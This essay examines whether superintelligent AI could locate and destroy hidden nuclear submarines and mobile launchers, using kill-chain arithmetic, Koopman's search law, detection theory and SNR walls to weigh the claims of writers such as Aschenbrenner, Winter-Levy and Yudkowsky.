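# Can greater intelligence replace sensors, platforms and weapons in finding and destroying nuclear forces?

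## The nuclear forces that hide, and the two views of what protects them

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking by threatening to answer with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive the adversary's first strike, so nuclear-armed states spend heavily to make part of their arsenals hard to destroy. They bury some missiles in concrete silos and hide others, mostly in ballistic-missile submarines or on mobile launchers. The submarines survive by staying undetected. Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry and fire a nuclear missile, and they survive by moving and hiding. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack a "second-strike capability". A disarming strike is an attack meant to remove that ability by destroying an adversary's nuclear forces before it can use them.

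Some writers on artificial intelligence now expect hiding to stop protecting nuclear weapons, because they think a machine far more capable than any human could find and destroy them. Their critics answer that seawater, distance and the supply of sensors and weapons limit what such a machine could do, and that cleverer analysis will not remove those limits. The dispute matters because, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence will not "rule the world" if its rivals can still destroy it. Goldstein and Salib also expect threatened states to take desperate measures, such as rigging their arsenals to launch automatically, if deterrence looks likely to fail.

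### What states hide, and how

The United States spreads its nuclear weapons across silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China have submarines too, but they also move missiles around on large trucks, which the United States does not do. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that the reason is political, because Americans would not put up with nuclear weapons on their highways.

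Public estimates from the mid-2020s put the number of ballistic-missile submarines at 14 for the United States, about a dozen for Russia, six for China, four each for Britain and France, and two or three for India. The same estimates put Russia's road-mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles at somewhat under 200 and China's at roughly 100, with a few hundred more Chinese launchers for shorter-range missiles. North Korea, India and Pakistan also have mobile launchers. Governments publish little of this information, and the launcher figures in particular could be off by tens. These forces are never all hidden at once. Some submarines are always in port for maintenance, Britain and France each aim to keep just one on patrol, and many launchers spend peacetime in garrisons at known locations. More of the force is hidden in a crisis, when launchers leave their garrisons and spare submarines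 put to sea.

A submarine on patrol can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and designers have spent decades making propellers, hulls and machinery quiet. Winter-Levy mentions that nuclear submarines are so hard for one another to detect that they sometimes collide. A British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

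On land, crews park launchers under netting, beneath bridges or in tunnels, and drive them in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud. Anyone searching for them has to watch from outside the country or from above it.

A single missile submarine carries dozens of warheads, and by Winter-Levy's figure as many as 200, so one survivor could devastate the attacker's cities. Destroying targets one after another would also warn the rest, which could then scatter or fire.

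Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on whether it is worth being able to destroy most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. Most academic theorists hold that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves nothing worthwhile, since the remaining 10% would still ruin the attacker. The other school, which has long shaped American policy under the name of damage limitation, sees a very great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. An AI that could find most of the launchers would therefore be useless according to the first school but important according to the second.

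### From detection to destruction

Militaries call the steps from finding a target to destroying it the kill chain. There are six: detect, identify, track, decide, strike, confirm.

An attacker must first detect a launcher that has left its garrison, for example when a radar satellite records a bright object on a forest road. A person or program must then identify the object, because a logging truck or a decoy may look much the same. Tracking means following the object as it moves, or finding it again after each gap in coverage. The decision to attack another state's nuclear forces would fall to a head of government, who would want to know about every other launcher and submarine before approving a strike on this one. The strike has to hit the launcher where it is when the weapon arrives. A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China,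 and a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost 20 kilometres in that time. The attacker must then look again to confirm whether the launcher was destroyed or must be fired on again.

The same steps apply at sea, but the work is different. The first sign of a submarine may be a faint hum, and to identify it the listener must rule out merchant ships, whales and friendly submarines. Tracking can mean trailing the submarine for days or weeks. This is a job for attack submarines, which carry torpedoes and cruise missiles and hunt other vessels. Tracking foreign missile submarines is one of the tasks of the American attack submarines at Guam, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s submarine dominance is under threat*.

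### Signal, noise and the time between looks

Every sensor picks up noise along with the signal from its target. The signal is what the target emits or reflects, and noise is everything else. When a hydrophone (an underwater microphone) is used to detect a submarine, the noise includes the sounds of waves, shrimp, rain and shipping. The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Turning up the volume does not improve this ratio, because it amplifies both.

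Engineers state such ratios in decibels (dB), because the numbers run over a huge range. The rule is

decibels = 10 × log₁₀ (signal power ÷ noise power).

Ten decibels is a factor of 10 in power, 20 dB a factor of 100, and 3 dB about a factor of 2. If a submarine's sound reaches the hydrophone with a hundredth of the power of the background, the ratio is −20 dB. Multiplying factors means adding their decibels, so gains and losses are easy to total. If a navy quiets its submarine by 10 dB, the submarine radiates a tenth as much sound power, and the listener must gain 10 dB to hear it as well as before. Moving closer would provide that gain, and more hydrophones or better computation on the same recordings might too, up to a point.

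Somebody also has to choose how strong a signal must be before the system reports it. A low threshold detects faint targets but also produces many false alarms, and raising it to reduce them causes the system to miss some submarines.

For launchers, the difficulty is more often time. Revisit time is the interval between two observations of the same place by a satellite or aircraft. If a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, then fifteen minutes after the last observation it may be anywhere within 10 kilometres, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour the circle covers about 5,000 square kilometres, because its area grows with the square of the time elapsed. A launcher that must keep to roads can reach only a small part of that area.

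### Three things intelligence could do

In military writing, "intelligence" usually means secret information about an adversary, but writers on advanced AI use the word to mean the capacity to reason, analyse, plan and invent. That capacity could affect hidden nuclear forces in three very different ways.

More intelligent AI could analyse data that sensors already collect, which would need no new hardware except computers. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably holds more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so pictures for training a recognition program are easy to find.

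Greater intelligence could plan the use of existing forces, including which patch of sea each aircraft should search, where each satellite should point and when, and which warhead should go to which target. It would not increase the number of aircraft, satellites or warheads.

AI could also invent and build new hardware, such as a new kind of sensor, a drone cheap enough to deploy by the million, or the factory that makes them. This use isn't limited by what exists today, but it requires materials, energy and time, however clever the designer, unless AI also makes hardware cheap.

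People who do not say which of these uses they mean misunderstand each other. One person says that a superintelligence would find the submarines, meaning that it would design machines to fill the ocean. Another hears a claim about better sonar software and replies that no software can recover a sound lost in the sea's background noise. Both may be correct. The uses also differ politically. Winter-Levy notes that rivals might never notice a leap in the analysis of existing data, whereas they could see sensors spreading across the oceans and start to respond.

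### Intelligence as decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He begins by arguing that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human minds, would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make decades of progress in military technology in a few years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the advantage of a 20- or 30-year technological lead. By his figures, the American-led coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

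He then applies the argument to nuclear forces. Better sensor networks and analysis could locate mobile launchers and "even the quietest current nuclear submarines". Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into the adversary's territory and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and a lead of months might be enough.

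Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he holds that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances. His few sentences on submarines and launchers give no detection range, search area or number of sensors, so they should be judged as a forecast from the general pace of invention. There is some reason to take that forecast seriously. Navies expect a missile submarine to serve for about 40 years. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster for a decade, a submarine launched at the start would face a century of progress, at today's pace, with three-quarters of its service life left.

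An AI-safety researcher, a former head of Google and an AI entrepreneur make a more cautious claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They list "superweapons" that AI might make possible, including a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide, and the ability to pinpoint every hardened mobile launcher. They too stress invention, and describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. But they write "might" and "could" where Aschenbrenner writes that success "seems likely", and their list includes AI that generates elaborate deceptions, which could help the side that hides. Their policy argument needs only the weaker claim, because they say that fear of such a breakthrough may be enough to make rivals sabotage an AI project before it succeeds.

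### The physical bottleneck

Winter-Levy and Lalwani published their answer in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and developed it in the 80,000 Hours interview. They grant that the other side has a plausible account of how submarines could be found. Machine learning would combine sonar, detectors of the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and satellite radar images of faint wakes, while robot vehicles patrolled underwater. But they argue that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of these vehicles, most of which have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Some sensors would have to sit in waters that the adversary patrols and can clear. Submarines are also getting quieter while the sea gets noisier. The side hiding its submarines would respond to the search, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against the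 real targets.

They concede more on land. AI is good at the sort of pattern recognition needed to pick launchers out of a mass of images, and Winter-Levy accepts that it might shrink the area to search or bomb by orders of magnitude. Their physical argument is therefore strongest for submarines, and for launchers it depends more on how the hider responds.

Bruce Jones and David Victor, writing only about the sea, argue in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) that the laws of physics, "for now", keep the oceans far from transparent. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that underwater physics sharply limits "kill webs", networks of connected devices that find and attack targets together, and that stealth will therefore matter more than connectivity. Jones gives some of the reasons in O'Connor's *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy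 at risk* (2026), citing the limits to "how far, how fast, and how much" one can communicate with an underwater drone, and the space, energy and computing power that a drone uses up in crossing an ocean. In the same article, Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute expects growing fleets of these drones to make the seabed more transparent over time.

Other specialists lean towards the physical view for the next decade or two. Eli Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, published in *International Security*, reviews quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It finds that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) brings a real gain, and that this gain is incremental and poses no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that can hide today. Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) adds that the technologies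 that threaten missile submarines can also protect them. However, the Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) judged that the oceans would probably be transparent by the 2050s, using a model whose probabilities it called subjective.

Near-term assessments of known technologies do not fully answer Aschenbrenner's claim, which concerns technologies that a superintelligence has yet to invent. Winter-Levy recognizes this and distinguishes inventions that nobody can foresee from extensions of present methods. Most of his detailed objections concern the extensions. He says of the unforeseeable inventions that even very powerful AI could not evade the laws of physics, and that governments would be slow to trust and absorb a sudden breakthrough. The critical question for him is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than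 the threatened states adapt. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, he thinks those states could fail to adapt in time, leaving a period in which their hidden forces were vulnerable.

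## Finding which step limits the whole task

How much a superhuman AI could do against hidden nuclear forces depends on how much each further gain in intelligence would add. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of labour or capital, with everything else held fixed, its marginal return. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes applying this idea to intelligence. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots.

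He lists five things that may hold a task back once intelligence is plentiful, and each has a counterpart in the hunt for nuclear forces. The outside world moves at its own speed, and a missile takes half an hour to reach its target. Data may be missing. Particle physicists cannot choose between their theories because accelerators give them too few measurements, and analysts cannot find a launcher that was never photographed. Some systems are too chaotic for even a very powerful AI to predict much further ahead than people can today, and a submarine captain who turned at random would be similarly hard to predict. People impose limits through laws, habits and governments, and here a head of government must approve the attack. Finally, physical laws impose limits, such as preventing radar from working through seawater.

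Amodei thinks it equally wrong to expect superior intelligence to solve everything within days and to expect it to add very little. He also distinguishes between the short and the long run, because an AI that lacks data now might later design an instrument to collect it. A claim about what intelligence can do should therefore specify a time frame. Within a week, only existing satellites, aircraft and missiles are available, and the calculations below treat them as fixed.

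With the hardware fixed, improving one step would usually raise the result more than improving any other. That step is the binding constraint. An analyst can find it by assuming each step in turn is perfect, leaving the others unchanged, and recalculating the result.

### When one input can replace another

The claim that intelligence can "replace" sensors or weapons is a claim about substitution. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other without changing the result. The rate of substitution is the amount of one input that a user can give up for each extra unit of the other, and it can vary. Better image analysis might let an air force find the same launchers with half as many photographs, and still better analysis with a third as many, but with no photographs it would find none. At that point the rate of substitution is zero. Pilots cannot replace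 aircraft at any rate, because each aircraft needs its own crew and extra crews cannot fly without extra aircraft.

"Can intelligence replace sensors?" therefore has no single answer. One has to ask how many sensors, for which step, and starting from what.

### The age of the data

Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile launcher on the road. The image takes 5 minutes to reach the ground, analysts need 30 minutes to find the launcher in it, commanders take 5 minutes to decide, and the missile flies for 30 minutes. The data age, the time between the last observation and the arrival of the weapon, is 70 minutes. If the launcher can move at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, it may be anywhere within 47 kilometres of where it was photographed when the missile arrives, an area of about 6,800 square kilometres.

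If an AI did the analysis instantly, the data age would fall to 40 minutes and the area to about 2,200 square kilometres. Software alone would shrink the area by a factor of three, more than it shrinks the delay, because the area depends on the square of the delay. Speeding up the analysis could not reduce the area further, because the radio link, the commanders and the missile take up the remaining 40 minutes.

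| What changes | Data age | Distance the launcher can cover | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 min | 47 km | 6,800 km² |
| Instant analysis | 40 min | 27 km | 2,200 km² |
| Instant analysis and decision | 35 min | 23 km | 1,700 km² |
| 10-minute missile flight only | 50 min | 33 km | 3,500 km² |
| Instant analysis and 10-minute flight | 20 min | 13 km | 560 km² |

A minute saved in analysis helps the attacker as much as a minute saved in missile flight, so an attacker who saves 30 minutes of analysis could use a missile that takes 30 minutes longer and be no worse off. Once analysis is instant, there is no more analysis time to save, so it can't make up for an even slower missile. The last two rows also show why it is hard to credit a gain to one improvement. A faster missile cuts the area roughly in half if the analysis stays slow, but to a quarter if the analysis is already instant.

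Since real launchers mostly keep to roads, a good analyst could rule out much of the circle or say which parts of it are more likely. This analysis reduces the uncertainty that builds up during the delay without shortening the delay itself, and its value depends on how predictable the launcher's crew is. An attacker could also send the missile new information in flight if a sensor is still watching the launcher.

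### How much area a searcher can cover

For submarines the attacker often has no recent sighting at all, only a large area of sea. The mathematics for this case is more than eighty years old. As Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, recounts, Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in a wartime research group of the US Navy developed it for hunting submarines, and the group had the main concepts by the spring of 1942. Koopman's random-search law is

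P = 1 − exp(−vwt/A).

P is the probability of detecting the target, v is the searcher's speed, t is the time spent searching, and A is the area that contains the target. The sweep width, w, is the effective width of the strip that the moving sensor searches. A sensor that detects every target within 1 kilometre on either side has a sweep width of 2 kilometres, and so does one that detects half the targets within 2 kilometres on either side. "Exp" means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets.

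The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the law by dividing the searcher's path into n short pieces. The searcher sweeps a total area of vwt, so each piece covers vwt/n and has a vwt/(nA) chance of containing the target. If the pieces lie at random relative to one another, the chance of missing the target on one piece is 1 − vwt/(nA), and the chance of missing it on all of them is (1 − vwt/(nA))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−vwt/A) as n grows. The derivation assumes that the target stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the search area A.

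A patrol aircraft that flies at 400 kilometres an hour with a sweep width of 2.5 kilometres (illustrative round numbers) sweeps 10,000 square kilometres in ten hours. If a submarine is somewhere in a million square kilometres of ocean, the aircraft has a 1% chance of finding it.

The four quantities enter the law only through vwt/A, which search planners call coverage, so they substitute for one another at a fixed rate. Ten aircraft that do not interfere with each other raise the chance to 9.5%, as does one aircraft with ten times the sweep width, or one that searches a tenth of the area because an analyst has correctly ruled out the rest. This is the strongest argument for replacing hardware with intelligence. An analyst who can shrink the area a hundredfold is worth a hundred aircraft, but whether he can depends on what information he has. Better processing can also widen w, within limits.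 But if w is zero, because nothing from the submarine reaches the sensor, P is zero for any number of aircraft.

Better route planning, by contrast, has a known limit. A random path covers some places more than once and misses others, while perfectly spaced parallel tracks never overlap. At a coverage of 1, a random search succeeds 63% of the time. Perfect tracks succeed every time if the sensor never misses inside its strip, and 79% of the time under the Coast Guard's standard model of visual search. The best possible planner therefore improves on chance by a little over half. At a coverage of 0.1, it raises the probability only from 9.5% to 10%. The larger the ocean compared with the search fleet, the less better planning helps, because a random path then rarely crosses itself. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in the newsletter Noahpinion, has suggested that intelligence in general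 has such a limit and that raising it is like "making the ball rounder". That seems right for flight paths but is much less obvious for invention, since nobody knows the greatest sweep width a future sensor could have.

Koopman's law also connects search with data age. Suppose someone sights a submarine, which then leaves at speed u in an unknown direction, and the aircraft arrives after a delay d. The area to search is now a circle that keeps growing. Adding up the ever-thinner coverage from the aircraft's arrival onwards gives

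highest possible P = 1 − exp(−vw/(πu²d)),

even if the aircraft searches for ever. With the aircraft above and a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour, the ceiling is 80% after a delay of two hours and 27% after ten. Five aircraft arriving after ten hours would do as well as one arriving after two. An attacker can thus make up for slow information with more aircraft, or for too few aircraft with fast information, as long as there was a sighting in the first place.

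### Multiplying the steps

Finding the target is still only part of the kill chain. The Coast Guard's rule for rescue searches is to multiply: if an area has a 75% chance of containing a life raft, and searchers have a 60% chance of seeing a raft that is there, they have a 45% chance of finding it. The same rule extends to the whole chain. Say that an attacker detects half the launchers, correctly identifies 80% of those it detects, keeps track of 60% of those, decides in time for 90% and hits 70%. The chance of destroying any given launcher is

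0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.15.

This calculation leaves out confirmation because it matters mainly for deciding whether to fire again. Each of these steps has a respectable success rate, yet 85% of the launchers survive. If AI makes identification and decision perfect, the share destroyed rises from 15% to only 21%. Perfect detection alone would raise it to 30%. Perfecting a step that succeeds with probability p multiplies the share destroyed by 1/p, so improving the weakest step can help most, while perfecting one that already works nine times in ten adds little.

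Each step's success rate must refer to the targets passed on by the previous step. A recognition program that scores 95% on clear photographs may do far worse on the blurred shapes it receives from the detection step.

A disarming strike also has to succeed against many targets at once. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, five will survive on average and the chance of destroying all of them is 0.6%. Even at 99% each, that chance is only 37%. In practice the outcomes won't be fully independent, because one breakthrough could expose all the launchers, and one flaw, such as a decoy that fools the recognition program, could save dozens of them.

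The most common error in this debate is to assume that improving one step improves the whole chain equally. An AI that reads satellite images a thousand times faster than a human analyst does not make it impossible for launchers to hide. In the example above, that speed reduces the area by only a factor of three. Writers on submarines make a similar error when they assume that detection ensures destruction. Buff, a novelist who writes about undersea warfare in *The Submarine Review*, pointed out that even if a sensor could detect submarines from far away, a detected submarine could still attack the sensor, the ships pursuing it and their torpedoes. He also listed limits that apply to every sensor, including the area it can search in a given time, the delay in processing its data, and its cost. Faster computation removes most of the delay but does little for the search rate, which depends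 on the number of sensors and the range of each.

Sceptics can make the opposite error by showing that one step resists improvement and concluding that the result cannot change. Under Koopman's law, a searcher who cannot widen the sweep may still raise the chance of detection by shrinking the search area.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models how much a partial improvement can speed up research, which bears on how fast AI could invent new military hardware. He treats a research project as many tasks, with a parameter for how badly a weak task holds back the rest. At the value he considers typical, infinitely productive machines at all the tasks that machines and other non-labour inputs now perform, about a third of spending, would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI were infinitely productive at just half of those tasks,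 progress would be 1.44 times as fast. But if infinitely capable AI also did 90% of the work that human researchers do, progress could be up to 225 times as fast. Jones's model therefore doesn't favour either side by itself. The result depends on how many of the tasks AI can take over, and he expects much smaller gains where experiments make up a large share of the work than in mathematics or software. The typical value comes from studies of how human teams perform, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation, and applying it to weapons research is a further one.

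### Where intelligence is the binding constraint

Better thinking would sometimes help more than anything else, for example when there is a backlog of unread data. If analysts can examine only a tenth of the images that satellites send down, they will miss about nine-tenths of the launchers in them. A program that reads every image as well as the analysts do would find about ten times as many without a new satellite. Winter-Levy believes that the United States holds more data than its analysts can process. If that is correct, the United States could gain partly in this way. The gain happens only once, because after the program has read every image, finding another launcher requires a new image or a better reading of an old one.

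Badly placed sensors are another case. For example, one aircraft might be able to search either of two equal zones of sea with a coverage of 1. If existing reports, properly understood, put the submarine in the northern zone with a probability of 90%, sending the aircraft north finds it 57% of the time, and sending it south finds it 6% of the time. A commander who ignores the reports and divides the same aircraft's effort equally finds it 39% of the time. But if the reports favour neither zone, even a superintelligent planner can do no better than that equal division and its 39%.

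Slow decisions can matter more than either. If leaders in the launcher example take an hour instead of 5 minutes, the data age rises to 125 minutes and the area to about 22,000 square kilometres, which cancels the entire gain from instant analysis. An AI could prepare options in advance and update them as launchers move, but it could not make a president approve a nuclear attack in 5 minutes based on its analysis.

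## How much more can be learned from the same sensor data

Once AI has worked through the backlog of unexamined satellite images and sonar recordings, it can extract more information from them only by analyzing them better. Engineers call the improvement in detection from better computation on the same sensor data "processing gain". Mathematicians have proved limits on this gain that apply to any program, however intelligent. But those limits depend on what other information the program has, and today's software may fall well short of them.

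### What no program can do

The most general limit comes from information theory, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. Let X be the position of a mobile launcher, Y a satellite image, and Z whatever a program computes from the image. If the program learns about the launcher only through the image, then

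I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that the image reveals about the position. This is the data-processing inequality. Sharpening a blurred photograph may help a person to read it, but it cannot restore a detail that left no trace in the pixels.

In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about eighty Iraqi Scud missile launchers. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, quotes the official air-power survey, which concluded that most or all of the objects destroyed were something else. Some were decoys, and others were vehicles such as tanker trucks, whose infrared and radar signatures were "impossible to distinguish" from those of launchers. If a tanker and a launcher produce exactly the same signature, no program can tell them apart from that sensor's data. However, the survey was describing the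 equipment of 1991, and a finer analysis of the same signals might have found some difference.

Signatures usually overlap without being identical, so a detector will miss some targets and report some false alarms. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which detector does best. For data y, it computes the likelihood ratio

Λ(y) = p(y | target) ÷ p(y | no target),

which is the probability of those data if a target is present, divided by their probability if it is absent. It reports a target whenever the ratio exceeds a threshold. No other detector with the same false-alarm rate finds more targets. To build it, though, someone has to know both probabilities, which requires a good model of the target and of the background.

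DOSITS's *Detection Threshold for Sonar*, a page on a teaching website about underwater sound, relates detections to false alarms with a formula. In a standard model where the strength of the received signal varies at random,

P(detection) = P(false alarm)^(1/(1 + SNR)).

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio after all receiver processing, written as a plain number, not in decibels. At a ratio of 10, the best detector finds 66% of the targets if the navy tolerates a false alarm on 1% of looks, and 28% if it tolerates one on only one look in a million. Raising the ratio to 100 would increase those figures to 96% and 87%. A more intelligent program cannot do better with the same data unless it uses information that the model leaves out.

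The Cramér–Rao bound limits how accurately anyone can estimate a position. If an estimate is right on average, its variance is at least 1 divided by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the data would change if the target were somewhere slightly different. A hundred independent measurements carry a hundred times the Fisher information of one, so the smallest possible error falls by a factor of ten, the square root of a hundred. For example, if a sonar measures the direction of a submarine 50 kilometres away with an error of 1 degree, the error in position is about 900 metres. A hundred such measurements could reduce it to 90 metres if the submarine stayed put. But averaging would not remove the error caused by mounting the sonar a degree out of line.

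Some data contain no information about the quantity that matters. If a listening ship and a submarine both hold a steady course and speed, the sound of a slow submarine nearby and a fast one far away can come from exactly the same series of directions, so no calculation from those directions alone can determine the distance. To find it, the ship has to turn and collect new data.

### What longer listening buys

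The usual way to detect a weak but steady sound is to listen for longer. How much this helps depends on whether the listener knows the phase of the sound, meaning where each wave is in its cycle.

A listener who knows the signal's phase can add up the samples in step. Over N samples the signal's amplitude grows N-fold, while the noise grows only by a factor of √N because it is as often positive as negative. The signal-to-noise ratio, measured in power, therefore improves by a factor of N. A listener who does not know the phase can only add up the power received and look for a small excess over what the noise alone would produce. That excess grows N-fold, but the random variation in the total grows by a factor of √N, so the power of the weakest detectable signal falls only by a factor of √N.

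| Listening time | Gain if the phase is known | Gain if the phase is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as long | 10 dB | 5 dB |
| 100 times as long | 20 dB | 10 dB |
| 1,000 times as long | 30 dB | 15 dB |

Each decibel gained this way lengthens the range at which a sonar can detect its target. But making a submarine 20 dB quieter increases the listening time needed to detect it from one minute to 100 minutes if the listener knows the signal's phase, and to 10,000 minutes, about a week, if he doesn't. In a week, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour covers almost 1,700 kilometres.

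Sound from machinery does not arrive with a perfectly regular phase for hours, because shaft speeds drift and the moving sea keeps changing the sound's path. Listeners therefore tend to add samples in step over short stretches and then add up the power of the stretches. If the drift is regular enough to model, an AI that modelled it well could lengthen the stretches and get a processing gain closer to 10 dB than to 5 dB for each tenfold increase in time.

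Another weakness of adding up power is that the listener must know how much power the noise alone would have in order to notice an excess. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, showed that small errors in assumptions about the noise can create an "SNR wall", a signal-to-noise ratio below which a detector is unreliable however long it collects data.

For the method that adds up power, the wall takes only a few lines to derive. Let σ² be the listener's best guess of the noise power, and suppose the true value may lie anywhere between σ²/ρ and ρσ², where ρ is slightly more than 1. A quiet sea containing a submarine whose sound arrives with power S has a total power of σ²/ρ + S. A noisy sea without a submarine may have a power of ρσ². The two totals are equal when

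S = (ρ − 1/ρ)σ²,

and a listener who measures only the total power then cannot tell the two seas apart, even with unlimited time. If the noise power is uncertain by 1 dB either way, the wall is at a signal-to-noise ratio of −3.3 dB. If it is uncertain by 0.1 dB, the wall is at −13.4 dB. To detect a signal that is ten times weaker, the listener must know the noise about ten times more precisely.

Most of the research on these walls concerns radio, where engineers want devices to detect and use empty frequencies. Conditions in the sea seem at least as hard to know precisely. Urick wrote in *Fluctuations of Signals and Noise in the Sea* that everything in underwater sound fluctuates because the water, the source and the receiver all move.

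Radio engineers have found ways around the wall, and their methods suggest what a more intelligent designer might achieve. *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008) proposed detectors that look for correlations in the received signals and need no estimate of the noise power. In its simulations, an uncertainty of 0.5 to 2 dB in the noise power made the ordinary power detector much worse, and more samples hardly helped. The new detectors kept improving with more samples and did almost as well as a power detector given the exact noise power. *Sensing Throughput Tradeoff for Cognitive Radio Networks with Noise Variance Uncertainty* (Bogale, Vandendorpe and Le, 2014) removed the wall by using noise measurements from an empty neighbouring band. A sonar operator does something similar when he compares a hum at one frequency with the noise at frequencies on either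 side.

However, the correlation method also has a wall. Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) proved in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* that it appears when engineers are unsure of the noise's "colouring", meaning how its power varies with frequency. The method avoids one assumption about the noise by relying on another, and errors in that second assumption limit what it can detect.

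### Outside knowledge and unused data

All these limits apply to a particular set of data and prior knowledge. If a program also has a map, W, the amount it can learn about the launcher's position rises from I(X; Y) to I(X; Y, W), which is never smaller and often much larger. A program with data on how temperature changes with depth can calculate how sound bends on its way to the hydrophone, and can use echoes from the seabed to help estimate distance instead of treating them as noise. A program with information about a launcher crew's habits can check the most likely hiding places first.

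American planners prepared this kind of knowledge for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Loss describes how fifteen intelligence agencies and military commands mapped the areas from which Scuds might be fired, the roads their launchers could use and the places where they might hide. No Scuds appeared during the campaign, so the maps were never tested. AI could do this for every road in a large country and keep the maps up to date. But someone still has to collect the facts it works from, and some of those facts soon become outdated. Chaotic systems, one of Amodei's five limits, are the extreme case. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that uncertainty at the scale of atoms can make their large-scale motion unpredictable surprisingly quickly. This applies to the small-scale turbulence that scatters sound in the sea, but not to the shape of the seabed.

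Present software may also leave much of the information in its data unused. Communications engineering offers a precedent. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 how fast anyone could send data reliably over a noisy channel, but engineers took until 1993 to find practical codes that came within one decibel of his limit. Better codes brought large gains over those 45 years, and less than a decibel of improvement remained after that. Outsiders cannot easily judge how close sonar is to its own limit, because navies keep their recordings and software secret. Sanchez expects an incremental gain from AI in passive sonar, which would fit a field that is already fairly close to its limit.

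A well-known dispute outside the military literature concerns how much a superhuman mind could infer from very little data. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the optimistic view in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, the average person is far cleverer than in our world, and stars begin to flicker in a pattern that delivers one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have received about four million bits, which turn out to be a picture of another universe. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals. People work out the other universe's geometry, revise their theory of its physics after the third picture, and predict the fifth almost exactly. Yudkowsky concludes that not even Einstein came close to using his observations efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis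 by the third frame.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from the same data. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and it reveals nothing about a quantity uncorrelated with it. He objects when people assume that, because a limit exists, it must be close to what humans already achieve.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the webcam could not support the inference. The machine would learn a great deal from the first few frames, such as that solid objects exist and that things accelerate, but later frames would mostly repeat what it already knew. Two apples would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which would seem to be evidence against masses attracting. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is under three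 trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much.

Averaging over countless videos would not help either, according to titotal, because the wind isn't purely random. Two apples close together may change the flow of air so that it pushes them very slightly towards each other, and a machine that doesn't know what wind is could not separate that push from gravity. This is essentially an SNR wall. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The pictures of an apple and of grass in titotal's essay were computer-generated, by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

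The two writers disagree partly because they set different standards. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would think relativity fairly likely, while Yudkowsky claimed only that it would consider relativity as one hypothesis among others. An attacker needs to meet titotal's standard, because he can't aim at a submarine if he has only a list of places where it might be. But titotal concedes that any real AI would have more data than a few frames of video.

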